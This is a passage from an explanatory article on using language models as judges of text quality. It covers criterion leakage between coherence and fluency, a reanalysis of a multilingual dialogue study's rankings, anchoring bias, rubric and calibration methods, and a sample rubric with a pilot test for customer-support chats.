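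Gemma's features suggest a different grouping. Of the features selective for coherence or relevance, 56% were selective for both. For coherence and fluency, the figure was only 32%. Two criteria can therefore have similar scores even when the features that track them are fairly different.

### Does the judge use what the probe finds?

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model used it to choose a score. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can recover the information, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge relied on the information. Haldar and colleagues' evidence is correlational, so it supports only the first claim.

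It also comes from only two judges and from summaries by systems older than current language models. Those summaries contain more surface errors than newer ones would, so a fluency probe has more to detect. Results might differ for conversations.

Feldhus and colleagues did intervene in the models, and their results suggest that different judgements share components. They traced which components affected five kinds of judgement, including whether a sentence was grammatically acceptable, whether two sentences meant the same thing and how positive a review was. In Gemma 3 12B, any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. In the models where they could separate the shared components from general knowledge, disabling them ruined the judgements but usually damaged factual knowledge less than disabling random components did.

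Shared components don't contradict the finding of criterion-specific features, since the same components could process information about grammar in one prompt and coherence in another. However, sharing them could let a fault on one criterion affect the score for another. Feldhus and colleagues didn't test this, because each task used different texts and none covered the coherence of a whole passage.

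Suppressing particular features would be a more direct test. *SteerRM* (2026) does this with reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. It finds the features that respond to formatting and switches them off during scoring. Researchers could likewise switch off the features that track fluency in a judge, then have it score the coherence of Marta's chat with and without its spelling mistakes. If the misspelled version lost a point with those features on but not with them off, they would be part of the reason that bad spelling lowered the coherence score.

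## Is coherence harder to judge reliably than grammar and fluency?

A judge that can tell coherence from grammar might still score coherence less reliably, because it seems harder to judge. "Gived" is a mistake in any context, but to notice that someone called Marta at the start of a chat is later called Peter, a judge has to remember the earlier text.

Researchers use "reliable" for at least three properties of a judge's scores:

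- Agreement with people: the judge scores Marta's chat roughly as a person would.
- Repeatability: the judge gives the chat the same score a second time.
- Stable rankings: the judge puts chatbots in the same order after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a change of language.

A judge can be consistent without distinguishing better chats from worse ones or agreeing with people. If it gives every chat 3 out of 3, its scores are perfectly repeatable but don't show which chats are better. If it always ranks chatbots by message length, its rankings may be stable, but people will often disagree with them.

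The most direct claim that coherence is judged less reliably comes from Chung and Freienthal. They report that a model judge ranked six text generators in much the same order across three related languages for grammar, readability and fluency, but in almost unrelated orders for coherence. The paper's average scores don't support the claim about coherence.

### The same scenarios in four languages

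Chung and Freienthal generated 10,000 customer-support dialogues each in Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and English. For each dialogue, they randomly chose an industry, a customer problem, a channel (email or chat), a junior or senior agent, a human or a bot, and a length of 4 to 16 messages. The options and their probabilities were the same in every language.

Six models wrote the dialogues, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4. The judge, GPT-5 mini, scored 100 dialogues for each model in each language. It used a single English prompt to score grammar and readability from 0 to 4 and coherence and fluency from 0 to 3. A separate prompt tested label recovery, the paper's measure of instruction alignment.

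The design assumes that if the scenarios are the same and only the language changes, the best generator in Estonian should also be the best in Finnish. On this assumption, if the judge's ranking changes, the judge must be wrong. But a generator may write better Finnish than Estonian, perhaps because it was trained on more Finnish, and then even a perfect judge would rank it differently in the two languages.

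Chung and Freienthal tried to rule this out with automatic measures. Their main evidence is that semantic similarity stayed between 0.89 and 0.94 for all generators and languages, which they take to mean that content quality was comparable. However, this measure compares a generator's dialogues with one another, and incoherent dialogues about the same topic would also be similar. In their limitations section, they concede that real differences in coherence remain possible.

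The rubric also mixes the two groups of criteria. Its definition of readability includes "overall coherence", and a text that is "completely incoherent and unreadable" scores 0. A judge that became worse at assessing coherence in Hungarian should therefore have had some trouble with readability too, yet the readability rankings hardly changed. For full marks on coherence, a dialogue also has to present a realistic business scenario.

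### Recalculating the rankings

In the main text, Kendall's tau for coherence was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. For grammar, readability and fluency, it was at least 0.70 for every pair of the three languages. Chung and Freienthal conclude that developers can use a model judge to compare surface-level quality across languages, but must calibrate it separately in each language before trusting it to judge coherence.

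The paper also lists each generator's average score, so readers can work out the rankings themselves. These are the averages for coherence:

| Generator | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

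The Estonian and Finnish rankings differ only in that GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 swap the top two places. The other 14 of the 15 pairs are in the same order, so tau is (14 − 1) / 15, or 0.87.

Hungarian has a tie at the top, which calls for the version of tau that allows for ties:

tau = (agreeing pairs − swapped pairs) / √(pairs not tied in language A × pairs not tied in language B)

Thirteen of the 15 model pairs are in the same order in Estonian and Hungarian, one is swapped (Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B), and one is tied in Hungarian. Tau is therefore (13 − 1) / √(15 × 14), or 0.83. It is also 0.83 between Finnish and Hungarian. The tie may only be due to rounding to two decimals, but breaking it either way would leave both tau values between 0.73 and 0.87.

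Each cell in the next table shows the tau from the paper's appendix, then the tau recalculated from the published averages.

| Criterion | Estonian–Finnish | Estonian–Hungarian | Finnish–Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| Readability | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| Fluency | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 1.00 |
| Coherence | −0.38 / 0.87 | −0.14 / 0.83 | 0.28 / 0.83 |
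| Label recovery | −0.15 / 0.14 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.14 |

The two sets of figures broadly agree on every criterion except coherence. The averages show slightly less stable rankings for coherence than for grammar, but the difference is one or two pairs out of 15, and the swapped generators are usually close together. Coherence averages cover a narrow range, so a small change in score can swap two adjacent generators.

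Chance variation between dialogues is very unlikely to explain the reported values. In all three languages, the top three generators lead the bottom two by more than four standard errors, so the order of six of the 15 pairs is secure. Tau would fall to about −0.06 only if eight of the other nine pairs were swapped.

The paper's figures for coherence also conflict. The main text gives a tau of −0.17 for Finnish and Hungarian, while the appendix gives 0.28 and describes that language pair as stable. The appendix also lists no swapped pairs for these languages, which would normally make tau 1. For Estonian and Finnish, it lists five swapped pairs and a tau of −0.38, but five swapped and ten agreeing pairs would give +0.33. Many ties could explain these differences, but the published averages contain only one tie. The taus and the counts may instead come from different calculations.

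These calculations use rounded averages from the preprint and don't reanalyze the dialogues. Chung and Freienthal presented the work at a workshop in March 2026, and the abstract in the proceedings still reports near-zero correlations. There appears to be no published reply. They released their code and dialogues, so someone could settle the matter by rerunning the analysis.

Even if the recalculated rankings are right, they don't prove that the judge assesses coherence well. In Estonian, its coherence ranking differs from its grammar ranking by only one swapped pair, so the coherence rankings could also have stayed stable because grammar influenced the judge's coherence scores.

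### Why was label recovery so unstable?

The label recovery rankings were unstable in both the paper and the recalculation. In this test, the judge reads the finished dialogue and tries to identify five of its settings, choosing each from a list of options. The score is the share it gets right, so Marta's chat scores 0.60 if the judge gets two wrong.

The method depends on readers being able to work out the settings from a good dialogue, but the lists of settings make this difficult. The 49 industries include both "games" and "gaming", and both "apparel retail" and "retail clothing stores". An agent's seniority may never show in a short exchange about an address.

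Random guessing also gets a surprisingly high label recovery score, about 0.31. Three of the five settings have two options, so a guessing judge would get each right half the time. It would pick the right one of 20 problems about 5% of the time and the right one of 49 industries about 2% of the time, which makes the average (50 + 50 + 50 + 5 + 2) / 5, or about 31%. Ten of the 18 label recovery scores for the three Finno-Ugric languages lie between 0.30 and 0.36, so ranking those ten is close to ranking guesses.

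The accuracy for each setting in Finnish shows where the difficulty lies:

| Setting | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | about 55–57% | 50% |
| Agent type | about 57% | 50% |
| Agent experience | about 48–51% | 50% |
| Problem | about 19–22% | 5% |
| Industry | about 9–11% | 2% |

The judge did better than chance at identifying the customer's problem, but was right only about one time in five. This is odd because it also called most of these dialogues logical and relevant, and the problem should be obvious in a coherent conversation about changing an address.

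Some of the differences are too large to be noise. GPT-4.1 mini's dialogues scored 0.62 in Estonian but 0.34 in Finnish, and Claude Sonnet 4's scored 0.36 in Finnish but 0.75 in Hungarian. A weak grasp of Finnish can't be the whole explanation, since the judge recovered only 37% of the settings from GPT-4.1 mini's English dialogues, compared with 77% from Claude's. Some generators may not have followed their settings, or the researchers may have compared some dialogues with the wrong settings. The published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

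Chung and Freienthal say that the instability of label recovery seems to come from the task and not the language, which limits its use for comparing languages. The task tests whether a model can choose from a long list as much as whether a dialogue followed its instructions, so the instability is weak evidence that judges generally find discourse-level criteria harder.

### Scores near the ceiling in English

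English was meant to serve as a reference point, since both the generators and the judge are strongest in it. But average scores for the English dialogues ran from 3.91 to 3.99 out of 4 for grammar, from 2.94 to 3.00 out of 3 for fluency, and from 2.90 to 2.99 out of 3 for coherence. Nearly every text got the top score, and this ceiling effect means the scores can't be used to rank the generators.

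In English, Mixtral averaged 3.97 for grammar and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 3.96. Mixtral ranks higher, but with 100 dialogues each, one point on one dialogue accounts for the difference. In Estonian, they averaged 1.63 and 3.17, so GPT-4.1 mini clearly had the better grammar.

Chung and Freienthal exclude English from their conclusions about coherence for this reason, but the problem affects the surface-level criteria just as much. Recalculated from the averages, tau between Estonian and English is 0.69 for coherence and 0.41 for grammar. Both figures depend on differences of a few hundredths of a point, so they are weak evidence that grammar is the less reliable criterion.

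A ceiling doesn't show that the judge is bad, because 4 was the correct score if the English dialogues really had no grammar mistakes. To learn whether the judge can rank English dialogues, researchers would need harder scenarios, weaker generators or a scale that distinguishes good from excellent.

### What happened when the prompt or the judge changed?

A native speaker translated the judge's prompt into Estonian, and GPT-5 mini scored the Estonian dialogues again with the translated prompt. This is the closest the paper comes to testing whether the scores are repeatable, although the prompt also changed between runs.

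Chung and Freienthal describe the differences as negligible. The largest were in coherence, where Command-R's average fell from 2.56 to 2.45 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 2.34 to 2.24. No grammar average changed by more than 0.04. By this measure, coherence scores were a little less repeatable, at least for the weakest generators.

The ranking of the generators, however, was more stable for coherence than for grammar. All six kept their places for coherence (tau = 1). For grammar, Mixtral and Llama 3.1 8B swapped places (tau = 0.87) because Llama's average rose from 1.61 to 1.64 while Mixtral's stayed at 1.63. The coherence scores changed more, but the gaps between generators were wide enough that their order stayed the same.

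Chung and Freienthal also compared GPT-5 mini with five other judge settings, including two versions of GPT-5.1 and three open models. Accuracy in each category differed very little across the judge settings, and they take this as a sign that the instability isn't specific to one judge. But they compared the judges only on label recovery and only in Finnish, so the results can't show whether another judge would rank the generators differently for coherence, or whether any judge's rankings would change between languages.

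### Do people find coherence harder?

The Estonian annotations don't support the idea that coherence is harder to judge than fluency. If it were inherently harder, people should disagree about it more, but the annotators' kappa was slightly higher for coherence (0.385) than for fluency (0.321). The comparison isn't quite fair, since they had only two options for coherence and four for fluency, and with only 100 dialogues, the difference is too small to show that coherence was easier.

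If anything, the annotators' averages suggest a problem with the judge's fluency scores. The annotators gave the Estonian dialogues an average of 2.11 out of 3 for fluency, while the judge's averages for the six generators ranged from 1.04 to 2.35, with a mean of 1.64. If the annotators' 100 dialogues came equally from all six generators, the judge scored fluency about half a point lower than they did. Chung and Freienthal call the judge's alignment with people imperfect, but they compare averages and don't correlate the two sets of scores, so we don't know how well the judge agrees with people on each criterion.

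Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) measured this for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*. Three native speakers scored 100 texts by six generators from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence and "language correctness", which the paper elsewhere calls language fluency. Three open models scored the generators' texts on the same criteria.

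The last column below compares how the judges and the native speakers ranked the six generators, calculated from the paper's average scores.

| Criterion | Agreement among speakers (alpha) | Judges' correlation with speakers | Tau between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.772 | 0.462 | 0.87 |
| Coherence | 0.694 | 0.334 | 0.73 |
| Language correctness | 0.770 | 0.162 | 0.14 |

Coherence has somewhat worse results than grammar in every column. The gap between the two correlations is uncertain because, with 100 texts, the true values could plausibly range from about 0.29 to 0.60 for grammar and 0.15 to 0.50 for coherence. Still, the results offer some support for the view that coherence is harder for both people and models to judge.

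Language correctness doesn't fit that view. The native speakers agreed on it about as well as they did on grammar, but the judges' scores were barely related to theirs. The judges gave their highest average score to GPT-2 base, a small model from 2019 that the speakers ranked fifth of six. A plausible explanation is that these judges know enough Bashkir to tell whether a text stays on one subject, perhaps through words they recognise from related languages or Russian, but not enough to tell when the phrasing is unnatural.

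How hard a criterion is to judge may therefore depend on the judge's weaknesses. A weak grasp of the language makes fluency hard to judge, and losing track of earlier turns does the same for coherence. SummEval is another exception to the rule in English that coherence is harder, since Gemma's and Qwen's ratings agreed with the experts' far less on fluency than on coherence, mostly because of how the two models used the scale.

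### Consistent verdicts across languages

Researchers studying multilingual judges more often test whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on parallel data in 25 languages, so differences between verdicts could not come from a generator writing some languages better than others. The tasks were question answering, maths, translation, summarisation and dialogue. The judges saw only the dataset's correct answers, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them.

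Fu and Liu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and can handle more than two raters. Here, each language counts as a rater. They report an average of about 0.3, but the values in their main results table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

These low kappas partly reflect another ceiling effect. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers on the question-answering data, with a kappa of only 0.14. At that acceptance rate, its verdicts in any two languages would match about 95.4% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to actual agreement of about 96.1%. GPT-3.5 was nearly always right, but its few mistakes fell on different questions in different languages.

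Other results can't be explained this way. For yes-or-no verdicts on maths, Llama 3.3 accepted only 64% of the correct answers and had a kappa of 0.10. Consistency was also generally worse for languages with little training data, and neither larger models nor a model trained for multilingual use was reliably more consistent.

These figures don show which criterion is hardest to judge, because each judge gave a single verdict on correctness and helpfulness. Yes-or-no verdicts were more consistent for dialogue, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.38, than for translation, with kappas of 0.08 to 0.17. But a verdict on whether a reply is correct doesn't measure coherence, and the dialogue data covered only four languages.

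Chung and Freienthal cite Fu and Liu's kappa of 0.3 as evidence that judges agree across languages even less than their own Estonian annotators agreed with one another. But the annotators' kappa measures agreement among three people reading the same dialogue, while Fu and Liu's measures one model's agreement with itself across translations of the same text.

A judge can also be consistent and wrong, so a developer who chooses one for consistency alone could pick the less accurate judge. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports both accuracy and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, for a model judge on six multilingual datasets. The judge had its highest kappa, 0.55, on the exam questions of MMLU-ProX, but it was right only 56% of the time. On the story endings of XStoryCloze, its kappa was 0.24 and it was right 74% of the time.

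*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) likewise finds that judges become much less reliable in languages with fewer resources, where researchers are least likely to have native speakers to check the scores. A survey by Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) found that studies using model judges in such settings often lack adequate human validation.

### Longer texts

Conversation length should matter more for coherence than for grammar. In a long conversation, a speaker has more earlier statements to contradict, while a grammatical error like "gived" is as easy to notice in the fortieth message as in the first. The Finno-Ugric study can't test this well because 70% of its dialogues were set to only four or eight messages.

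*DiscoX* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) collects 200 specialist texts, averaging about 1,700 tokens, for translation between Chinese and English. Its scoring system uses separate model judges for accuracy (60 points), fluency (20) and appropriateness of style and culture (20). Another judge then removes duplicate penalties, so that a translation doesn't lose points for both accuracy and fluency because of the same missing sentence.

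Language experts checked the verdicts of five judge models on 50 translations, which gave 250 sets of verdicts for each criterion. They approved 98.4% for accuracy, 96.4% for appropriateness and 95.2% for fluency. Fluency had the lowest approval rate, but only eight fewer approvals than accuracy. "Fluency" here covers grammar, smooth sentences, logical coherence and consistent terminology, so the figure can't show whether the judges made the extra mistakes on surface-level or discourse-level faults.

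The same system agreed with experts much less often when Zhao and colleagues tested its scores instead of its explanations. Given two translations of a text, it favoured the same one as the experts 55.6% of the time. An expert who reviews a list of errors can confirm that each one is real without noticing missing errors or considering how much each error should count. A high approval rate for a judge's verdicts is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than similar scores from people who haven't seen those verdicts.

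When ranking whole translation systems, it agreed with the experts 85% of the time. Averaging the two figures gives 70.3%. Other versions of the scoring did worse on this average:

| Version | Average agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Separate judges, duplicates removed | 70.3% |
| Separate judges, duplicates kept | 66.0% |
| Accuracy judge alone | 62.5% |
| One judge for all three criteria, detailed prompt | 55.9% |
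| One judge, simple prompt | 24.9% |

A judge that scored only accuracy agreed more closely with the experts than did a judge that scored all three criteria from a detailed prompt. Adding criteria to a single prompt may therefore have made the scores less reliable overall, although with a sample of 50 texts the difference could be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the full benchmark three times for six of the translation models. The total scores were fairly repeatable, with standard deviations between 0.21 and 1.36 points out of 100. These totals average over 200 texts and combine all three criteria, so large changes in a single text's fluency score could cancel out.

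## How can a rubric keep the criteria apart, and when should they be merged?

In the *DiscoX* translation tests, a system with one judge per criterion agreed with experts more often than a single judge that scored every criterion. Separate judges cost more to run, however. Other ways to keep scores apart are to change the rubric's wording, the form of the answer or the text that the judge sees.

### One criterion per call, or all at once?

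A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. So if a model judge scores coherence and then fluency in the same reply, the coherence score can influence the fluency score. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score the SummEval summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores. They also had GPT-3.5 score coherence first, second, third or fourth among the criteria, and its agreement with the experts (Kendall's tau) was 0.400, 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 respectively.

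That decline is small, and anchoring may not explain all of the 0.979. The comparison was with human scores, not with GPT-4's scores from separate calls, and Hu and colleagues found a lot of overlap even with separate prompts.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a number in the prompt changes a score. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its earlier score. That score was chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed.

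The note also included an attempt number, so the earlier score may not have caused the whole drop. That earlier score was also for the same text as a whole, not for another criterion. Still, a developer who scores each criterion in a separate call should leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

Separate calls reduce halo. In the Brazilian essay study, Sunkavalli found that they roughly halved it, with a reduction in five of the six judges. But less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026), Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two arrangements using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges scored 5,003 text-criterion pairs from nine sets of texts, including dialogues, chatbot replies and learners' essays. A score counted as accurate if it exactly matched the human label.

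Three judges and nine sets gave 27 comparisons. Accuracy was about the same in 16, seven were inconclusive, and four showed a clear difference. In those four, scoring the whole rubric at once raised accuracy on the learners' essays by 5.9 percentage points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini, but lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on answers to general questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on chatbot replies. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the two gains remained significant in the main test.

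Luna's gain on the essays also hid a loss on one criterion:

| Criterion | Accuracy, one criterion per call | Accuracy, whole rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 44.6% | 32.6% |
| Syntax | 13.2% | 30.6% |
| Vocabulary | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Phraseology | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Luna scored the essays much more harshly than people did. If scoring all four criteria together drew its scores closer to one another, its cohesion scores would have become harsher and the other three more lenient. That would produce this pattern, but accuracy figures alone can't confirm the explanation.

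Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times for DeepSeek. Most of the cost comes from the judge's output, which has to cover every criterion either way. The extra cost is easier to justify for a developer who needs to know which criterion failed than for one who only wants scores that are accurate on average.

### Definitions that say what to ignore

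A rubric's definition of coherence can include an instruction to ignore spelling. This is easy to add, but Hu and colleagues, and later Li and Chaturvedi, found that such instructions made little difference.

Kapetanovic and colleagues had mixed results when they told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores. On one summary, a note about an earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 without this instruction and by 0.46 with it. The instruction worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories. A wrong label in the prompt reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the instruction its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was there. Such an instruction is therefore worth trying, but a developer has to check that it works for the task.

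Precise scale points may help more. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) suggests that its best model, Llama 3.1 70B, concentrated on formal correctness, while people were more lenient if they could understand the essay. A judge can apply its own standard more easily to a scale point such as "some errors" than to "two or three errors". Rao and Callison-Burch propose testing a grammar scale that names observable features instead of calling the top level native-like, but they haven't done so.

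### How much do the scale and prompt matter?

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models as judges, using four scales and three levels of prompt detail. The judges rated how positive or how toxic sentences were. With every score converted to a scale from 1 to 7, a judge's mean score differed from the human mean by only 0.11 points on average.

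Changing the scale could still shift the average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points. A scale from −3 to 3 was the main cause, perhaps because judges took 0 to mean "neutral" and not "moderately toxic". Scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 were slightly more accurate than the two seven-point scales, with an average error per sentence of 0.44 points compared with 0.55.

Stureborg and colleagues found no such advantage for a 100-point scale. GPT-4's average agreement with the SummEval experts was 0.339 on a scale from 1 to 5, 0.428 from 1 to 10 and 0.383 from 1 to 100. On the 100-point scale, the GPT models often gave scores such as 90 and 95 and rarely went below 60. That scale was the best of the three for coherence but the worst for fluency.

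Longer prompts improved Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity ratings but hardly changed their positivity ratings. In a separate task, judges marked answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, and detailed prompts made them stricter but no more accurate overall. Wrongly accepted answers made up 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. None of these tasks involved fluency or coherence, but they show that changing the prompt can change the scores of the same texts.

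The order and labels of the scale points can also affect scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends listing the highest score first, or labelling the levels with letters or Roman numerals.

### Checklists and error counts

A checklist replaces a broad criterion with specific yes-or-no questions. For coherence in Marta's chat, these might include "Does the agent ask for information that Marta has already given?" and "Does the customer's name stay the same?" A bad overall impression is less likely to affect the answers, because a grammar error like "gived" has no bearing on whether a name changed.

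In one version of *Check-Eval* (2024), a model turns a criterion's definition into a checklist and then applies the checklist to the text. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes two other methods, TICK and RocketEval. TICK builds its checklist from the instruction that produced the text, so it suits judging whether the text follows that instruction. RocketEval gives the items different weights, which matters because a missing delivery address, for example, is worse than a missing greeting.

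A checklist covers only the faults its author thought of, and its questions may not help. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists didn't always improve evaluations. Even the items it classed as negative often resembled ones people had written, so an item can look sensible without being useful.

In error counting, the judge marks each fault in the text and assigns it to a category. Translation researchers often use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which also records how serious each error is. In a common version, the judge deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Marta's "I order a kettle yesterday, but I gived you my old adress" would lose 3 points for grammar and spelling, and a reply from an agent who called her Peter might lose 5 for coherence.

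When judges mark each error, researchers can see why a score fell. If a judge marks "gived" as both a grammar error and a coherence error, a researcher can see the duplicate and remove it. But counting errors takes longer than giving a score, and long texts need an adjustment such as points per 100 words. Error counting also suits grammar better than fluency, because a message that is stiff and sounds translated may contain no single phrase that a judge can mark as wrong.

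### Hiding what the judge doesn't need

A developer can show the grammar judge the sentences in random order and leave out the scenario or source text, so that neither misplaced turns nor factual mistakes lower the grammar score. The evidence for this method is indirect, because Hu and colleagues didn't repeat their perturbation tests with the source hidden.

A grammar judge shown one message at a time will miss faults such as a change of register or grammatical gender between messages. The rubric can count those faults under coherence, or the grammar judge can read one speaker's messages together.

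To keep bad grammar from affecting coherence scores, which hiding context can't do, a developer could have an editor correct the grammar before another judge scores coherence. The editor would have to leave names, facts and the order of messages unchanged, since changing "Done, Peter" to "Done, Marta" would remove a coherence fault.

### Calibration and LLM-Rubric

Calibration adjusts a judge's scores to match human scores on a sample of texts. The simplest method subtracts the average difference between the two. Sunkavalli tried this on the Brazilian essays, which are scored out of 1,000. The judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored essays and to 160 with 100. A large error remained because the judges still disagreed with people about which essays were better.

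Subtracting a constant doesn't separate the criteria either, since it leaves the correlation between their scores unchanged.

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, use a more elaborate form of calibration to predict how satisfied a particular person would be with a conversation. Their judge, GPT-3.5, read conversations about Microsoft's Azure software and answered nine questions in separate prompts. Eight covered criteria such as naturalness, conciseness and the quality of citations, and one asked about overall satisfaction. The method then works as follows:

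1. For each question, record the probability that the judge gives to each possible answer, usually 1 to 4.
2. Feed all these probabilities into a small neural network.
3. Train the network on human answers to all nine questions, then train it further on overall satisfaction alone.
4. Have the network predict the probability that a particular person would give each overall score.

Each weight in the network has a part shared by everyone and a part specific to one person, so the network can learn that some people are stricter or care more about citations. The prediction is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the probabilities of scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the prediction is 2.9.

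The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 people gave to generated conversations. They then tested it on 223 real conversations, rated by the people who had taken part in them.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own overall score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Its overall score, calibrated to each person | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| LLM-Rubric, using all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |

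Guessing the same average score every time gave an error of 0.82, so GPT-3.5's own score was worse than no judgement at all. The extra questions clearly helped, but the errors and correlations are hard to reconcile. For any set of predictions, the smallest possible error is:

smallest error = standard deviation of the human scores × √(1 − correlation²)

On the generated conversations, the standard deviation was about 0.82 and LLM-Rubric's correlation was 0.40, so its error should have been at least 0.75. The paper reports an error of 0.40, possibly because the researchers calculated the correlations separately for each person, which would leave out the differences between strict and lenient people.

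LLM-Rubric is better suited to predicting an overall score than to keeping the criteria apart. For example, its network predicts a person's naturalness score from the judge's answers to all nine questions. If that person tends to give lower naturalness scores when citations are bad, the network can learn to do the same.

### A sample rubric for Marta's chat

The rubric below is for short chats in which a customer of an online shop changes a delivery address. It lists the highest score first and describes every scale point.

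| Criterion | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality, including spelling | No errors | One error | Two or three errors | Four or more errors |
| Fluency | A competent speaker could have written every sentence | One sentence sounds awkward or translated | Two or more do, but no more than half | More than half do |
| Readability | A customer would understand every sentence on first reading | One sentence needs a second reading | Two or more do, but no more than half | More than half do |
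| Coherence | Every message fits the rest of the chat | One contradiction, unclear reference or misplaced turn | Two or three such faults | Four or more, or a reader can't tell what happened |
| Instruction alignment | The agent changes the address as asked, and the chat meets every other requirement | The agent changes the address as asked, but the chat misses another requirement | The customer asks for the change, but the agent doesn't make it | The customer doesn't ask to change a delivery address |

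Each criterion gets its own call, with different text and instructions:

- For grammaticality, the judge sees the sentences in random order and ignores awkward but correct wording.
- For fluency, it sees the same sentences and scores them as if someone had corrected the grammar and spelling.
- For readability, it sees them again and ignores errors that don't make a sentence harder to understand.
- For coherence, it sees the whole chat in order, without the scenario, and ignores wording and spelling.
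- For instruction alignment, it sees the scenario and the chat, and ignores the quality of the writing.

The fluency rule is narrower than the usual definition, under which bad grammar also makes a sentence less fluent. The narrower rule keeps "gived" from lowering both the grammar and fluency scores. A developer who prefers the usual definition can expect the two scores to fall together.

### Testing the rubric before using it

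A pilot of the perturbation test shows whether the judge follows these rules. The developer takes about 30 good chats, makes five damaged versions of each, and writes down the expected score drops before scoring anything. Each cell below shows the expected drop and an invented result, separated by a slash.

| Damage | Grammaticality | Fluency | Readability | Coherence | Instruction alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
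| Three grammar or spelling errors | 2 / 1.8 | 0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.0 |
| Two translated-sounding sentences | 0 / 0.1 | 2 / 1.7 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0.0 |
| Two long, hard sentences | 0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0.6 | 2 / 1.5 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.0 |
| Agent uses the wrong name once | 0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0.0 | 1 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.0 |
| Chat is about a refund | 0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0.0 | 3 / 2.9 |

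The judge in this example lowers the fluency score for bad grammar despite the instruction. If the drops have a standard deviation of 0.8 across the 30 chats, the average drop of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.8/√30, or about 0.15, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The developer could rewrite the fluency definition, use a different judge or accept that fluency includes grammar.

The wrong name lowered the coherence score by only 0.2, so the judge usually missed the fault or ignored it. The zeros elsewhere in that row are therefore no evidence that the judge separates coherence from grammar. The developer should try a more obvious fault, such as an agent who asks for the address again after Marta has given it.

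Scores also change when the same request is repeated. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated whole-rubric requests, 13.8% of Luna's verdicts changed, as did 7.4% of Gemini's and 12.1% of DeepSeek's. The developer should therefore score the undamaged chats twice and treat a drop as leakage only if it is larger than the usual change between runs. People should also score some of the damaged chats, without seeing the originals, to check whether the expected drops are reasonable.

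The pilot needs repeating when the judge model changes. In the Brazilian essay study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points out of 1,000. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually detect four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

### When should criteria be merged?

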